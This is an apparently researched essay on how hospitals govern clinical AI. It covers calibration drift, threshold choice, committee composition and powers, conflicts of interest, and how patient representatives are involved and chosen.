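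People often choose a model's target because the data are easy to get. According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, many cancer-imaging models aim to match an expert's outline of a tumour or predict how a scan will look, whereas patients care about living longer and avoiding complications. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) want review bodies to make investigators justify both what their data stand for and how well their models perform. A committee could ask a provider for the same justification.

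### What discussion cannot detect

Drift in calibration is one of the problems that committees can miss. Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system estimated the risk that a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours.

| | Validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
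| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

A calibration slope of 1 means the risk estimates have the right spread. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high estimates too high and low estimates too low. In the first six months, the ranking of patients hardly changed, but the estimates became less reliable.

Nobody could detect that a system overstates risk just by discussing individual cases. Suppose a system predicts a 20% risk of deterioration for a group of patients, but only 14% of them now deteriorate. Among 20 such patients, a committee would expect four to deteriorate and would see about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 2,000 patients, an analyst would expect 400 and find about 280, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

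Kopanitsa also found that missing and late data tended to accompany or precede the loss of calibration. Software can count missing data immediately, but the diagnoses that one of the systems predicted took two to eight weeks to confirm. The study has a single author, covers one organisation and does not name the systems, so it cannot show how common this pattern is elsewhere.

Discussion can also give too much weight to a vivid case. In the screening example, a committee might vote for setting A after hearing from one of the 30 patients whose cancer setting B missed. The 1,274 additional people who would get a false alarm under A are harder to picture, and the committee would not hear from them. A is the better choice only if its benefits outweigh those false alarms too, so members ought to see the full counts before they hear the patient's story.

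Measurements of a system's performance after deployment can be misleading, because an alert that leads staff to prevent harm can look like an error. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that this distortion grows as a system becomes better at preventing harm. One remedy is to hide the system's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its performance on them. This would give the hospital reliable figures, but it might put those patients at risk, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

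### Writing the values into the test

An engineer might object that none of this calls for a committee, because someone could write the values down in advance, for instance "act at a risk of 1%", and anyone could then apply them. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* similarly took a model for emergency patients and lowered its threshold one percentage point at a time until, in every demographic group, the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians did. The paper presents this as an analytic exercise, not a policy recommendation, but it shows that a fairness rule can be made into a precise criterion. Criteria fixed in advance also have an advantage over a committee, because nobody can adjust them after seeing which system did best.

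The provider often writes the criteria for a technical check by default. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, researchers tested two products at their manufacturers' default thresholds. They could not adjust the thresholds to their own hospital because the necessary scores and settings were not available for both products. A manufacturer that sets one default for all its customers cannot account for how long patients at a particular hospital wait for a follow-up scan.

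Clinicians could also choose the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme in which analysts give the clinical team a table showing the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at several thresholds, and the team picks one. This sensibly separates measurement from judgement, but the people making the judgement will not undergo the treatment. The infection study also tested a threshold of 42.3%, the probability at which half of primary care clinicians would reportedly treat. That figure describes what clinicians do, and patients who dread antibiotics or an untreated infection might want a different one. Researchers do not routinely fill this gap. According to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trials of medical AI do not commonly measure the outcomes that patients consider important.

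Written criteria can also become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose the screening programme adopts setting A because p is 1%, and then expands to younger people, of whom 40 in 10,000 have the cancer. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, A will find 38 of those cancers and B will find 34. Finding each of the four additional cancers now means about 324 more false alarms, and B has the higher net benefit even at p = 1%. A rule to use setting A would be out of date, although nobody's values had changed. A rule to act at 1% would still work, so it is better to record p than the setting.

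Even p can become outdated. If a blood test replaces the biopsy, a false alarm does less harm and p should fall. If the waiting list for biopsies grows so long that false alarms delay treatment for people with cancer, p should rise. An analyst can report that the waiting list has doubled, but deciding how much to change p takes the same kind of judgement as choosing it. The engineer is right that this does not require frequent meetings. In a stable programme, one careful decision might last for years, provided that someone is responsible for noticing when it needs revision.

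*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask about an AI tool, including what the model predicted and who bears the consequences when it is wrong. The table below groups questions like these by what is needed to settle them.

| Question | Settled by | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How many ill people does the system miss at a given threshold? | Measurement | Outcomes for enough patients |
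| Do 10 in 100 people with a stated risk of 10% become ill? | Measurement | A calibration test on local patients |
| Has calibration drifted since last year? | Measurement | Repeated tests on pooled data |
| Can an outsider alter the system's outputs? | Measurement | A security test |
| How many false alarms is one more cancer found worth? | Judgement | A view of the harms on each side |
| Is a higher miss rate in children acceptable if adults benefit? | Judgement | A view of what is fair |
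| Which threshold should the hospital use? | Both | Error counts and a choice of p |
| Does the target stand for what patients need? | Both | A statement of the need and a test against other targets |
| Which groups should the check compare? | Both | Data on where errors occur and a view of which differences matter |
| Should the hospital hide outputs from some patients to monitor the system? | Both | An estimate of the risk and a decision on whether to accept it |

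## Who sits on the committee and what it can decide

Choosing a threshold or a target takes both measurement and judgement, and few people in a hospital can do both well alone. Professional and public bodies therefore mostly recommend a group of patients and staff from several professions. They suggest similar members but differ on which ones are required, and they are much vaguer about what the group may decide.

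### Recommended members

In the French draft guide, Renner and colleagues suggest a committee for large hospitals that must include health professionals, lawyers, biomedical engineers, specialists who connect software to the hospital's information system, security experts and patient representatives. An ethics adviser and the data protection officer join them where the hospital has these posts. In a middle-sized hospital, the AI officer might be a clinician or a quality manager working with existing bodies such as the commission that handles patients' complaints. Doctors in independent practice carry the responsibility themselves.

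The US National Academy of Medicine, which advises on health policy, published a code of conduct for AI in 2025. According to *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026), the code calls for oversight teams of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, companies and patient groups. The guidance says a hospital should designate at least one person with technology expertise to lead its use of AI, but only that the rest of the team "could include" managers, compliance and security staff, clinicians and people who reflect the needs of those affected. It gives both patients and staff as examples of people in that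 last group, so a hospital could choose an employee instead of a patient and still follow the guidance.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29 articles on governing AI in health care and collected the recommendations that at least two of them shared. One recommendation was to have a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients or other members of the target group.

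| Seat | French draft guide, large hospitals | US code of conduct | Joint Commission guidance | Review of 29 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Required | Recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Data scientists or AI specialists | Engineers instead | Recommended | One technology expert, ideally in AI | Recommended |
| Lawyers | Required | Not listed | Optional, as compliance staff | Recommended |
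| Security staff | Required | Not listed | Optional | Not listed |
| Ethicists | Where available | Recommended | Optional, as compliance staff | Recommended |
| Patients | Required | Recommended | Optional | Recommended |

### What each member contributes

A hospital that wants to use a deterioration score would ask each committee member a different question. A physician knows which patients would get different treatment because of an alert. If hardly any would, the alert is useless, however accurate it is.

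Nurses know how the score's inputs are recorded, for example whether staff on a busy ward count a patient's breaths or estimate them. None of the four lists names nurses, so a hospital could fill every clinical seat with physicians. Cary and colleagues object to this because nurses enter much of the data, are often the last to act on a recommendation, and can warn of too many alerts or of problems during shift handovers. They acknowledge that few studies have measured how much nurses' involvement in design improves a tool, and several of them work at nursing schools. But nurses would respond to most of the alerts from a deterioration score, so it would be odd to approve one without asking them.

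A data scientist can recalculate the score's error rates on the hospital's own patients and tell the others whether a bad month reflects more than chance. An engineer knows which version is running and what the software does when a laboratory result arrives late. A lawyer checks the contract terms and whether the hospital's insurance covers AI use, which Renner and colleagues advise hospitals to confirm with their insurer. Security staff find out where patient data go, which is especially important for software that records consultations. An ethicist can point out that a technical choice, such as which groups to compare, is also a choice about fairness. Patients know what it is like to receive a false alarm or learn that a tool missed their illness.

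Cary and colleagues would also like to hear from pharmacists, social workers and case managers. A committee that included everyone with a useful contribution might have fifteen members, who could rarely all meet at once. Two of the proposals that Hussein and colleagues reviewed address this by placing specialised subpanels under an executive committee, so that, for instance, people with IT expertise lead the monitoring.

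### Four kinds of committee

The hospital AI committee is easy to confuse with three other bodies that may look at the same software. The table shows how they usually differ.

| | Hospital AI committee | Human warranty committee | Research ethics committee | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | All AI systems in one organisation | Cases handled by one system | A proposed study | Results of a trial in progress |
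| Main question | Should the hospital use this system, and on what terms? | Do these cases show a fault? | Is it acceptable to ask people to take part? | Is it still right to continue? |
| Role of the supplier | Supplies evidence | Is a member | Submits the study plan, if it runs the study | Does not see the interim comparison |
| Power | Depends on its charter | Depends on what the hospital and supplier agree | Can refuse approval | Advises whoever runs the trial |

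A human warranty committee includes the supplier because the supplier can explain why the fracture tool missed a case and can change the tool. The supplier would be out of place on the hospital AI committee, where it would take part in judging its competitors' products.

The two research committees have a narrower remit. In a trial that randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the fracture tool, a research ethics committee would review the plan beforehand, including the risks to patients and how the researchers will ask for consent. During the trial, a data monitoring committee would compare the two groups and could advise the researchers to stop if patients in one of them were clearly coming to harm. If the hospital then adopted the tool for everyone, far more patients would depend on it, but neither committee would have a further role.

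### A language model in patients' records

Some systems reach patients without a trial. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that the Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels built into its electronic records. Doctors can ask it to summarise a patient's history, find a result, draft part of a note or suggest diagnoses. The hospital's ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study", which allowed the hospital to use the assistant in live care without a formal clinical trial protocol.

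The hospital's medical leadership collectively authorised the assistant. The hospital also consulted its data protection officer and notified the Belgian medicines agency of a device made in-house. A network of physicians called "champions" helped to design the assistant and reviewed it for an hour before launch. They also try out each new model in their own work, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release it to everyone or reject it. This gives clinicians real influence over updates. But Griot and colleagues list no patients among the people who shaped the oversight arrangements, only medical leaders, lawyers, security staff and frontline clinicians.

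Nobody was assigned to check whether patients' diagnoses got better or worse. The researchers chose not to measure clinical outcomes because they thought a first deployment was the wrong time for a controlled study. Yet 121 of the 482 conversations in the month-long pilot began with a request for possible diagnoses, and in one of them the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

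The hospital relied on its doctors to report errors, and they rated only 47 of 815 answers. They flagged an invented statement in just one of those, but Griot and colleagues caution that so little feedback can't show how common such errors are. After the pilot, the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over five months 1,028 of them used it, but the volume of feedback fell.

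The ethics committee's classification was defensible because the assistant was optional and showed its sources. The classification also let the hospital improve the software quickly. But a trial might have had a data monitoring committee, and without one the hospital needed another group to look for harm. A hospital AI committee could have required, as a condition of approval, a monthly check of, for example, fifty answers against the records behind them.

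### From advice to suspension

According to Cary and colleagues, the American code of conduct leaves each hospital to define who may decide what. A committee's charter, the document that sets out its authority, is therefore as important as its list of members. A charter can give the committee the power to advise, attach conditions, refuse or suspend.

When a committee can only advise, management makes the decision. The Joint Commission and CHAI describe a governance structure responsible for "aiding in" the selection, implementation and oversight of AI tools, and a purely advisory committee would fit that description.

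A committee can approve a useful system with conditions that limit its risks. It might approve the fracture tool for adults only and require the emergency department to report missed fractures after six months. The reporting requirement works better if approval expires unless the department submits its figures, because the department then has a reason to collect them and the committee does not have to chase anyone.

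The power to refuse a system matters most before staff have come to rely on it. Renner and colleagues recommend that hospitals deploy each system only after institutional validation, and they give the committee the task of validating uses, which means little unless the committee can also reject a use.

Suspending a system is harder because people already use it. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) recommend periodic audits that can lead a hospital to retrain or withdraw a system. The charter should also name someone who can switch a system off immediately if a sudden fault appears, and the committee should decide later whether and when to switch it back on.

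It also helps to agree in advance on what would trigger a suspension. For the emergency department that sees 40 wrist fractures a month, the committee might suspend the tool if it misses eight in one month, which would rarely happen unless the tool had drifted.

### A central design and a distributed one

Duke University Health System in North Carolina reviews its clinical algorithms under a single framework. A model has to pass several checkpoints between development and use, which Hussein and colleagues describe as regulatory stop points. The framework covered 52 models when Duke's staff published an account of it. One body that reviews all the models can apply the same standard to each and may notice when two departments have the same problem.

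Emory Healthcare in Atlanta leaves more to its departments. Nabile Safdar, its chief AI officer and a radiologist, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become "a choke point in the system". Emory encourages clinical specialties and other departments to set up their own AI governance, since they know what they need. Certain triggers send a decision to a higher level:

- the AI deals with patients on its own;
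- it behaves as an agent, carrying out tasks without a person directing each step;
- someone involved has a conflict of interest;
- staff are using AI without authorisation.

Emory's chatbots that remind discharged patients to collect their medicines would meet at least the first of these criteria. The fracture tool would normally meet none of them, so the radiologists could approve it themselves, although emergency doctors would be its main users and would have to deal with its false alarms. None of the four criteria depends on how well a system performs. Safdar's team evaluates performance centrally, so it could still notice drift, but adding a performance criterion, such as a monthly limit on missed fractures, would make the design safer. Hashimoto and colleagues warn more generally that when departments buy AI separately, nobody sees the risks across the whole organisation.

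No published comparison shows whether patients are safer under Duke's design or Emory's, and the account of Emory's design comes from the person who runs it. The better choice probably depends on how many proposals a hospital receives and how many of its systems cross departmental boundaries.

### Conflicts of interest, appeals and dissent

Hospital staff, as well as suppliers, may have a stake in a system's success. A surgeon may be a paid consultant to the supplier, a department head may have promised savings, and the hospital's own data scientists may have built the model under review. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that half of the American hospitals using predictive AI had models of their own.

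Developers often know best where a model is weak, so a committee that excluded them would lose information. It can instead ask them to declare their interest, answer questions and leave before the decision. Saint-Luc's arrangement is less independent, because the champions who judge each update also helped to design the assistant. Although they had good reason to want a working tool, they might have been slower than an outsider to conclude that the assistant didn't work.

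Staff also need a way to raise problems after a system is approved. Renner and colleagues recommend an alert or appeal channel for any professional who thinks a system is making care worse, or who sees its recommendations conflict with clinical judgement. The channel might lead to an internal ethics committee, the quality department or medical management. They suggest that the hospital report each year how many concerns were raised and what it did about them. If concerns could go only to the committee that approved the system, its members would be reviewing their own decision. The Joint Commission and CHAI want the hospital's board to receive regular updates on AI use and outcomes, so a worried committee, or its critics, can take concerns to the board.

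None of the four membership recommendations calls for recording dissent, but doing so can help a committee decide what to measure later. Suppose a committee approves a low threshold for the deterioration score, and a nurse votes against it because she expects staff to start ignoring the alerts. If the minutes include her reason and not just the approval, the committee knows to check how many alerts went unanswered after three months.

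Such a check requires usable records of what the hospital's systems did, which many hospitals may not keep. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

### How many hospitals have a committee

In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, which Chang and colleagues analysed, hospitals that used predictive AI could name several groups as accountable for evaluating it.

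| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals using it |
|---|---|
| A specific committee or task force | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| More than one of these | 74% |

Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, about 47% of all hospitals both used it and had a dedicated committee. That figure is rough because only 51% of hospitals responded, though the researchers weighted the answers to compensate. The person replying was also typically the chief information officer, who may have counted a group that seldom meets. The figures don't show who the members were or whether they could refuse anything.

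Chang and colleagues compare the overlapping responsibilities to those in banks, where frontline staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison is too favourable to hospitals, because banks give each line a different job, while a hospital that names four accountable groups may not have decided which is in charge.

There is less evidence about who takes part. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* reports a survey of 36 American research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders were involved in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres. Nurses, patients and community representatives were involved significantly less often than senior and departmental leaders. The survey covered decisions in general, not committee seats, and well-funded research centres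 are not typical hospitals. But if patients rarely take part even there, the seats that the guidance recommends for them may often be empty.

Meanwhile, committees have more to review. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. Hospitals with any AI used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes listed in the survey. A committee that started with one sepsis alert may also be responsible for consultation notes, billing codes and a chatbot.

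### Committees for show

Critics can say that a committee without the power to stop a deployment exists mainly to reassure people. Management has usually spent money and made promises by the time it asks for advice, so it has a strong reason to go ahead. Afterwards it can cite the committee as proof that someone examined the system. Outside certification does not answer this objection. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI in 2026, but according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification assesses a hospital's governance and safeguards and does not validate individual AI products.

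Defenders of advisory committees can argue that advice sometimes carries great weight. Data monitoring committees only advise, yet researchers who continued a trial against that advice would probably have to justify the decision to regulators and the ethics committee. This argument holds only if someone outside management sees the advice. A hospital that doesn't want to give its committee a veto could get much of the same effect by requiring the director to answer each recommendation in writing and send both the recommendation and the answer to the board.

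Outsiders can also look at a committee's record. If it has gone several years without refusing, limiting or withdrawing a system, the objection is probably right, but it's also possible that departments drop weak proposals because they know the committee will ask for evidence.

### Committees as a bottleneck

A committee could become the choke point Safdar worries about partly because proposals may arrive faster than it can examine them. If it meets monthly and can properly examine three proposals per meeting but receives four, twelve will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait four months. The delay harms patients if the delayed system works. At the MASAI trial's gain of 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, a programme that screens 2,000 women a month would find about eleven fewer cancers during a four-month delay.

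The usual response is to sort proposals by risk. If departments can approve two of the four proposals themselves, the committee receives only two a month and the backlog disappears. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a similar approach to monitoring, with frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic checks on tools that help with paperwork. Sorting is also risky, because whoever classifies a proposal as minor in effect approves it. The committee could guard against this by examining a few randomly chosen minor proposals each year.

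Some delay is also worthwhile. Waiting a few months for local figures would have been justified for the sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases.

### Small hospitals

Suppose a small hospital uses AI for nine purposes, and a committee of ten meets every three months to discuss each one for half an hour. The meetings take 180 working hours a year, not counting the time members spend reading documents. Cary and colleagues want hospitals to give nurse leaders protected time for this work, which is difficult where there is nobody to cover their shifts. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic centres with specialists in data science and statistics, and they propose a five-level scale so that a hospital can aim for the level its resources allow.

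In 2024, 59% of American hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest, according to Chang and colleagues. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) concludes that some hospitals are adopting generative AI without complete safeguards, so they may not be ready to check it.

Most replies to this objection propose sharing the work. Renner and colleagues recommend shared committees and tools for the *groupements hospitaliers de territoire*, the regional groups of French public hospitals, with one hospital supporting the others. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest partnerships with specialty societies and insurers. The Joint Commission and CHAI do not require a separate team and advise hospitals to use existing quality and safety structures where they can. In May, CHAI (2026) published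 governance playbooks meant to suit organisations at any level of resources.

A shared committee can compare products and read contracts for ten hospitals almost as easily as for one. It is less likely to know that one of them has no radiologist at night to catch a fracture the software missed, so each hospital still needs its own figures and a named person who can switch a system off. A general practitioner working alone can use a regional group's advice on which software to buy, but has no colleague on site to question how she uses it.

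## What patient representatives add and how they are chosen

"Patient involvement" may mean informing a patient, asking for her consent, consulting patients, or giving them a committee seat with a vote. Each of these gives patients control over something different. A hospital can also give patients a seat on a committee without giving them any influence.

### One system, four kinds of involvement

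Suppose a hospital buys software that records consultations and drafts the notes.

| | What the hospital does | What patients can change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The doctor says that software will record the conversation | Nothing directly, though a patient can ask to check the note |
| Asking consent | The doctor asks the patient whether she agrees | Whether the software records her own consultation |
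| Consulting | The hospital asks 200 patients what worries them about recording | Whatever the hospital chooses to act on |
| A seat with a vote | Two patients vote with staff on the terms of use | The rules for every patient, if they win enough votes |

Consent gives a patient firm control over her own consultation only if she can refuse without losing anything. If the doctor no longer types notes, a patient who refuses AI note-taking may end up with a worse record. France Assos Santé, in its 2024 manifesto *L'intelligence artificielle au chevet des malades ?*, calls for patients to be able to give or withdraw their agreement to the use of AI in their care, with a safe and effective alternative if they need one. French law generally requires only that professionals inform them.

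Someone also has to decide how much consent to ask for. The American Hospital Association (2026) describes a hospital AI committee that set the level of consent for this kind of software and made sure that patients could opt out or use another procedure where needed. Patients in the consulting room can only accept or refuse what such a committee has arranged, but a patient member could argue for changes, such as asking doctors to pause the recording when a patient mentions violence at home. The member could not consent on anyone else's behalf, so her vote does not replace asking each patient.

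Patients can be consulted without having any power over the decision. A hospital might learn from its 200 patients that most want the audio deleted within a day, and still keep it for a year. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a paper on governing clinical AI, distinguishes patients who help to shape a system's purpose from patients who help to oversee it in operation, and notes that most guidance covers only the first role. It warns that patients' input may be "consultative rather than consequential" unless some part of the organisation must receive and act on it.

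### What patients are said to contribute

Supporters of including patients on these committees say that patients know about burdens that records do not show, have their own view of which errors are acceptable, notice badly worded information, and make decisions more legitimate. Much of this is still not backed by evidence.

The claim about burdens has the most support. A patient may know, for instance, that every false deterioration alert means a nurse wakes her at night, while the record shows only a normal blood pressure. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, recruited 14 patients for a programme that assesses the ethics of AI tools. After a year, Mello, Nag and colleagues wrote in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (2026) that patients with extensive experience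 of care there could point out problems in the workflows around a tool, and that involving them had not delayed the assessments.

That verdict comes from people who organised the programme or took part in it as patient representatives, so they had reason to judge it favourably. It also does not show what the assessments would have missed without patients. In a stronger test, researchers could have two groups assess the same tools, one with patients and one without, and see which group predicted more of the problems that appeared in use.

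Complaints can also reveal burdens. In September 2024, patient representatives met in Corte, Corsica, and discussed software that helps emergency doctors at the Ajaccio hospital read X-rays. According to France Assos Santé, they said that some hospital user committees, which review patients' complaints, had heard from people whose vertebral fractures went undiagnosed and who then suffered intense pain and late treatment. The representatives suspected that AI detects these fractures less reliably than other fractures, and wanted radiologists to check for them more carefully. The complaints do not show that software had read these patients' X-rays, but they give an analyst a reason to measure the tool's sensitivity for vertebral fractures.

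The claim about acceptable errors still rests on the argument that patients live with the consequences, but this does not show that they would choose differently from clinicians.

France Assos Santé offers an example of how to word information for patients, but no trial. Patients about to have an MRI scan want to know why they need this scan and not another, whether it will hurt, and how the result will affect their care, rather than the physics. A notice about note-drafting software might likewise start with who will read the note and how to correct it, and explain language models later. It also has to make sense to people who know nothing about AI. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* cites a 2025 survey of 778 rheumatology patients in Germany, 37.9% of whom said they did not know about AI at all. A hospital could cheaply test whether patient members improve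 a notice by showing half the people in a waiting room the staff's version and the other half a version that a patient member had revised, then asking everyone what they are free to refuse.

Legitimacy is harder to test, partly because people confuse it with trust. According to the same article, many patient organisations say that trust depends on involving patients early and continuously. Even if they are right, a committee could increase trust in a bad system. The argument from legitimacy, which Green makes for public approval, holds whether or not people trust the result.

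Larger public debates can be only loosely connected to decisions. More than 11,500 people contributed or voted in a consultation before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. They supported developing AI for diagnosis but also wanted AI limited to specific uses and sectors. France Assos Santé warned that some organisations may have left out the views of citizens reluctant to see AI enter public life.

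In a smaller exercise, pupils from four high schools in the Paris region spent a year debating health AI with the Health Data Hub, the public body that helps researchers access French health data. They drafted early proposals, and one pupil said she had known nothing about how such data were used or stored. In an interview with France Assos Santé, the Hub's Caroline Guillot said the debate had contributed to its work, but she named no decision it had changed.

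### How often patients have a seat

There are few hard figures on patient involvement. Mello and colleagues describe patients as "largely excluded" from AI governance in American healthcare organisations. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* surveyed 36 research centres and likewise found that patients took part in decisions far less often than senior leaders. In Britain, a radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that many NHS trusts still had no AI committee and did not know who should be on one.

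Some patient representatives in France did not know there was medical AI to oversee, so they could not ask for a seat on an oversight committee. At a workshop in Rennes in December 2024, one said they had not realised how many healthcare establishments already used AI.

*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes the Health Data and Technology Advisory Board at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The board is made up of patients and community members. Researchers, clinicians and managers can present projects to the board, and its members respond with impressions and concerns. Patients may speak more freely when staff are not in the majority. But the board only advises the clinic's leaders, and a different board assesses whether a technology is suitable for clinical use.

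### What patient bodies ask for

In the section on responsibility that opens its December 2024 manifesto, France Assos Santé calls for patients to sit on the groups that review AI systems in real use. It wants these groups to examine how professionals use the results, as well as errors in the algorithm, and it wants both professionals and patients to hear what the groups have corrected. The European Patients' Forum surveyed patient organisations across Europe and found that they too were worried about how little providers involve patients in development.

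The second part is about whether organisations use AI for the right purposes. French social security bodies use algorithms to choose which people on subsidised health cover to check for fraud. France Assos Santé objects that the scoring criteria are secret, that the checks seem to fall more heavily on people such as single mothers and those with disabilities, and that the agencies refuse to consult anyone beforehand. The association also doubts that AI should be used to detect fraud, and would rather use it to find people who are entitled to cover but have not claimed it. A committee asked only whether the scores were accurate would miss much of what these objections cover.

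In the third part, from March 2025, the association calls for patients to help define what AI is used for and to join the bodies that govern it. It also calls for regular national debates, and says that patient representatives may legitimately ask whether staff use the time AI saves them to be with patients.

France Assos Santé has an interest in patient representatives sitting on these committees, because its member associations would probably fill many of the seats. Elise Rodriguez of Action Santé Mondiale, a group that campaigns against health inequalities, told the association that civil society should also monitor algorithms, press the authorities and go to court.

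### Choosing the members

| Where members come from | What they are likely to know | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' associations | One illness in depth, and how others live with it | People with no association |
| The hospital user committee | Complaints and the hospital's procedures | Patients who never complain |
| Open recruitment | Varies with who applies | People without the time or confidence to apply |
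| Random selection | What ordinary patients notice | People who decline the invitation |

Patient associations are the quickest source of representatives. When Ethik-IA needed patient members for human warranty committees, it asked France Assos Santé to find them. One volunteer was Gérard Perrier, a patient representative from Joigny in Burgundy. Surgeons had cut a nerve in his arm while removing a rare cancer, and he believes AI might have prevented this by helping with the diagnosis. His experience gives him a serious interest in medical AI, but also a reason to hope that it works.

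*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which analyses Singapore's guidelines, raises a broader problem with recruiting through advocacy groups. People recruited this way tend to understand health information well, use digital tools easily and already be receiving care, so they may not realise that a notice is confusing or that an opt-out form is available only online.

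Members of a hospital user committee know what patients complain about, but many complaints will not mention AI because the patient did not know it was used. France Assos Santé wants these members trained to recognise AI's part in a complaint. Renner and colleagues suggest a yearly summary of staff concerns, partly so that those concerns can be linked to patients' complaints.

A hospital could choose representatives at random from the people a system has assessed, including those who have never complained or joined a group. Many would decline, and those who accepted would be new to the work. A reasonable compromise is to have one or two permanent members from the user committee and to convene a randomly chosen panel for decisions that depend heavily on values, such as choosing a threshold.

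### Training, payment and outside interests

Perrier accepts that representatives will have to make an effort to learn enough about AI systems. Patients interviewed for *Principles and Strategies for Interest‐Holder Engagement in Health Guideline Development* set a higher bar for a similar role, helping to govern the writing of medical guidelines. They thought it required strong language and scientific skills as well as experience of an illness. But a hospital that selected for those skills would get even more of the people whom associations already over-represent. It would do better to choose members first and then train them, perhaps with a half-day on the error counts of a system it already uses.

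Payment also affects who can take part. A retired teacher can attend an unpaid meeting on a Tuesday afternoon more easily than a cleaner who would lose half a day's wages. But a member who depends on the money may hesitate to annoy the hospital. A flat fee for each meeting, with a fixed term that managers cannot cut short, would reduce that pressure.

Companies that make medicines and devices fund some patients' associations, so a member's association may receive money from the provider under review. The member may not know about it, so the hospital should also ask the association. HAS did a similar check on the working group for its AI guide, comparing the members' declarations of interest with Transparence-Santé, a public database in which French health companies must disclose agreements, payments and benefits. A patient member with a tie to the provider should follow the same rules as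 a surgeon with one.

A patient association may also have non-financial ties to an oversight scheme. If it helped to design the scheme, it may be slow to conclude that the scheme does not work. France Assos Santé, for example, contributed to a guide to human warranty committees. Ethik-IA led the work on the guide, and AFNOR, the French standards body, published it. According to Ethik-IA, the guide provides for patient representatives on these committees.

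### A disagreement about false alarms

Suppose a hospital has to choose between the two settings of cancer-screening software compared earlier. Setting A finds 20 more cancers than setting B but raises 1,274 more false alarms, each leading to the offer of a biopsy. On a committee of ten, the eight staff members vote for B because the biopsy clinic is already full. The two patient representatives vote for A because they would rather have a needless biopsy than a missed cancer.

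Patient representatives can lose a vote and still have influence, if a good argument from them could have changed the outcome. The result of eight votes to two, which critics could cite, is therefore not enough to show that patient seats are token. The two representatives have a good argument that a full clinic may be a reason to open another session, not to miss 20 cancers. Their seats matter if the staff have to answer that argument before the decision stands, but very little if a manager settled on B before the meeting.

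Perrier's experience is somewhere in between. He says that human warranty committees accept patient members well but can easily forget them, and he wants patients to have more than a symbolic place. Outside AI, *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, about a steering committee at a Québec university hospital, cites studies in which patients' influence depended on a clear role, access to information, representativeness, authority to decide and the other members' willingness to make room for them. A veto would give patients more power, but it would also let two people expose more than a thousand others to needless biopsies.

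Patient representatives' lack of technical knowledge matters less than critics suppose. To choose between A and B, a member needs the error counts and a good description of what a biopsy involves, but doesn't need to understand how the software works. An untrained member might still be swayed by hearing that B is right more often, but clinicians might be too, so they might also benefit from the half-day of training.

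A more serious objection is that one person can't speak for all patients. If both representatives came from a cancer patients' association, they probably had cancer or cared for someone who did. People who had a false alarm have little reason to join one. By recruiting there, the hospital would have biased the patient seats towards A before anyone saw the figures.

Defenders reply that representatives are there to raise questions, not to act as delegates for every patient. That is enough for a review of workflows, where one person can spot a problem that affects everyone, but not for a vote on a trade-off that divides patients. For this trade-off, the hospital should ask a random sample of the people it has screened, including some who had needless biopsies, which option they prefer. The representatives could check the wording of the question, because people may answer differently if they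 are told only about the 20 missed cancers or only about the 1,274 false alarms. If most of the sample preferred B, the two representatives should lose the vote.

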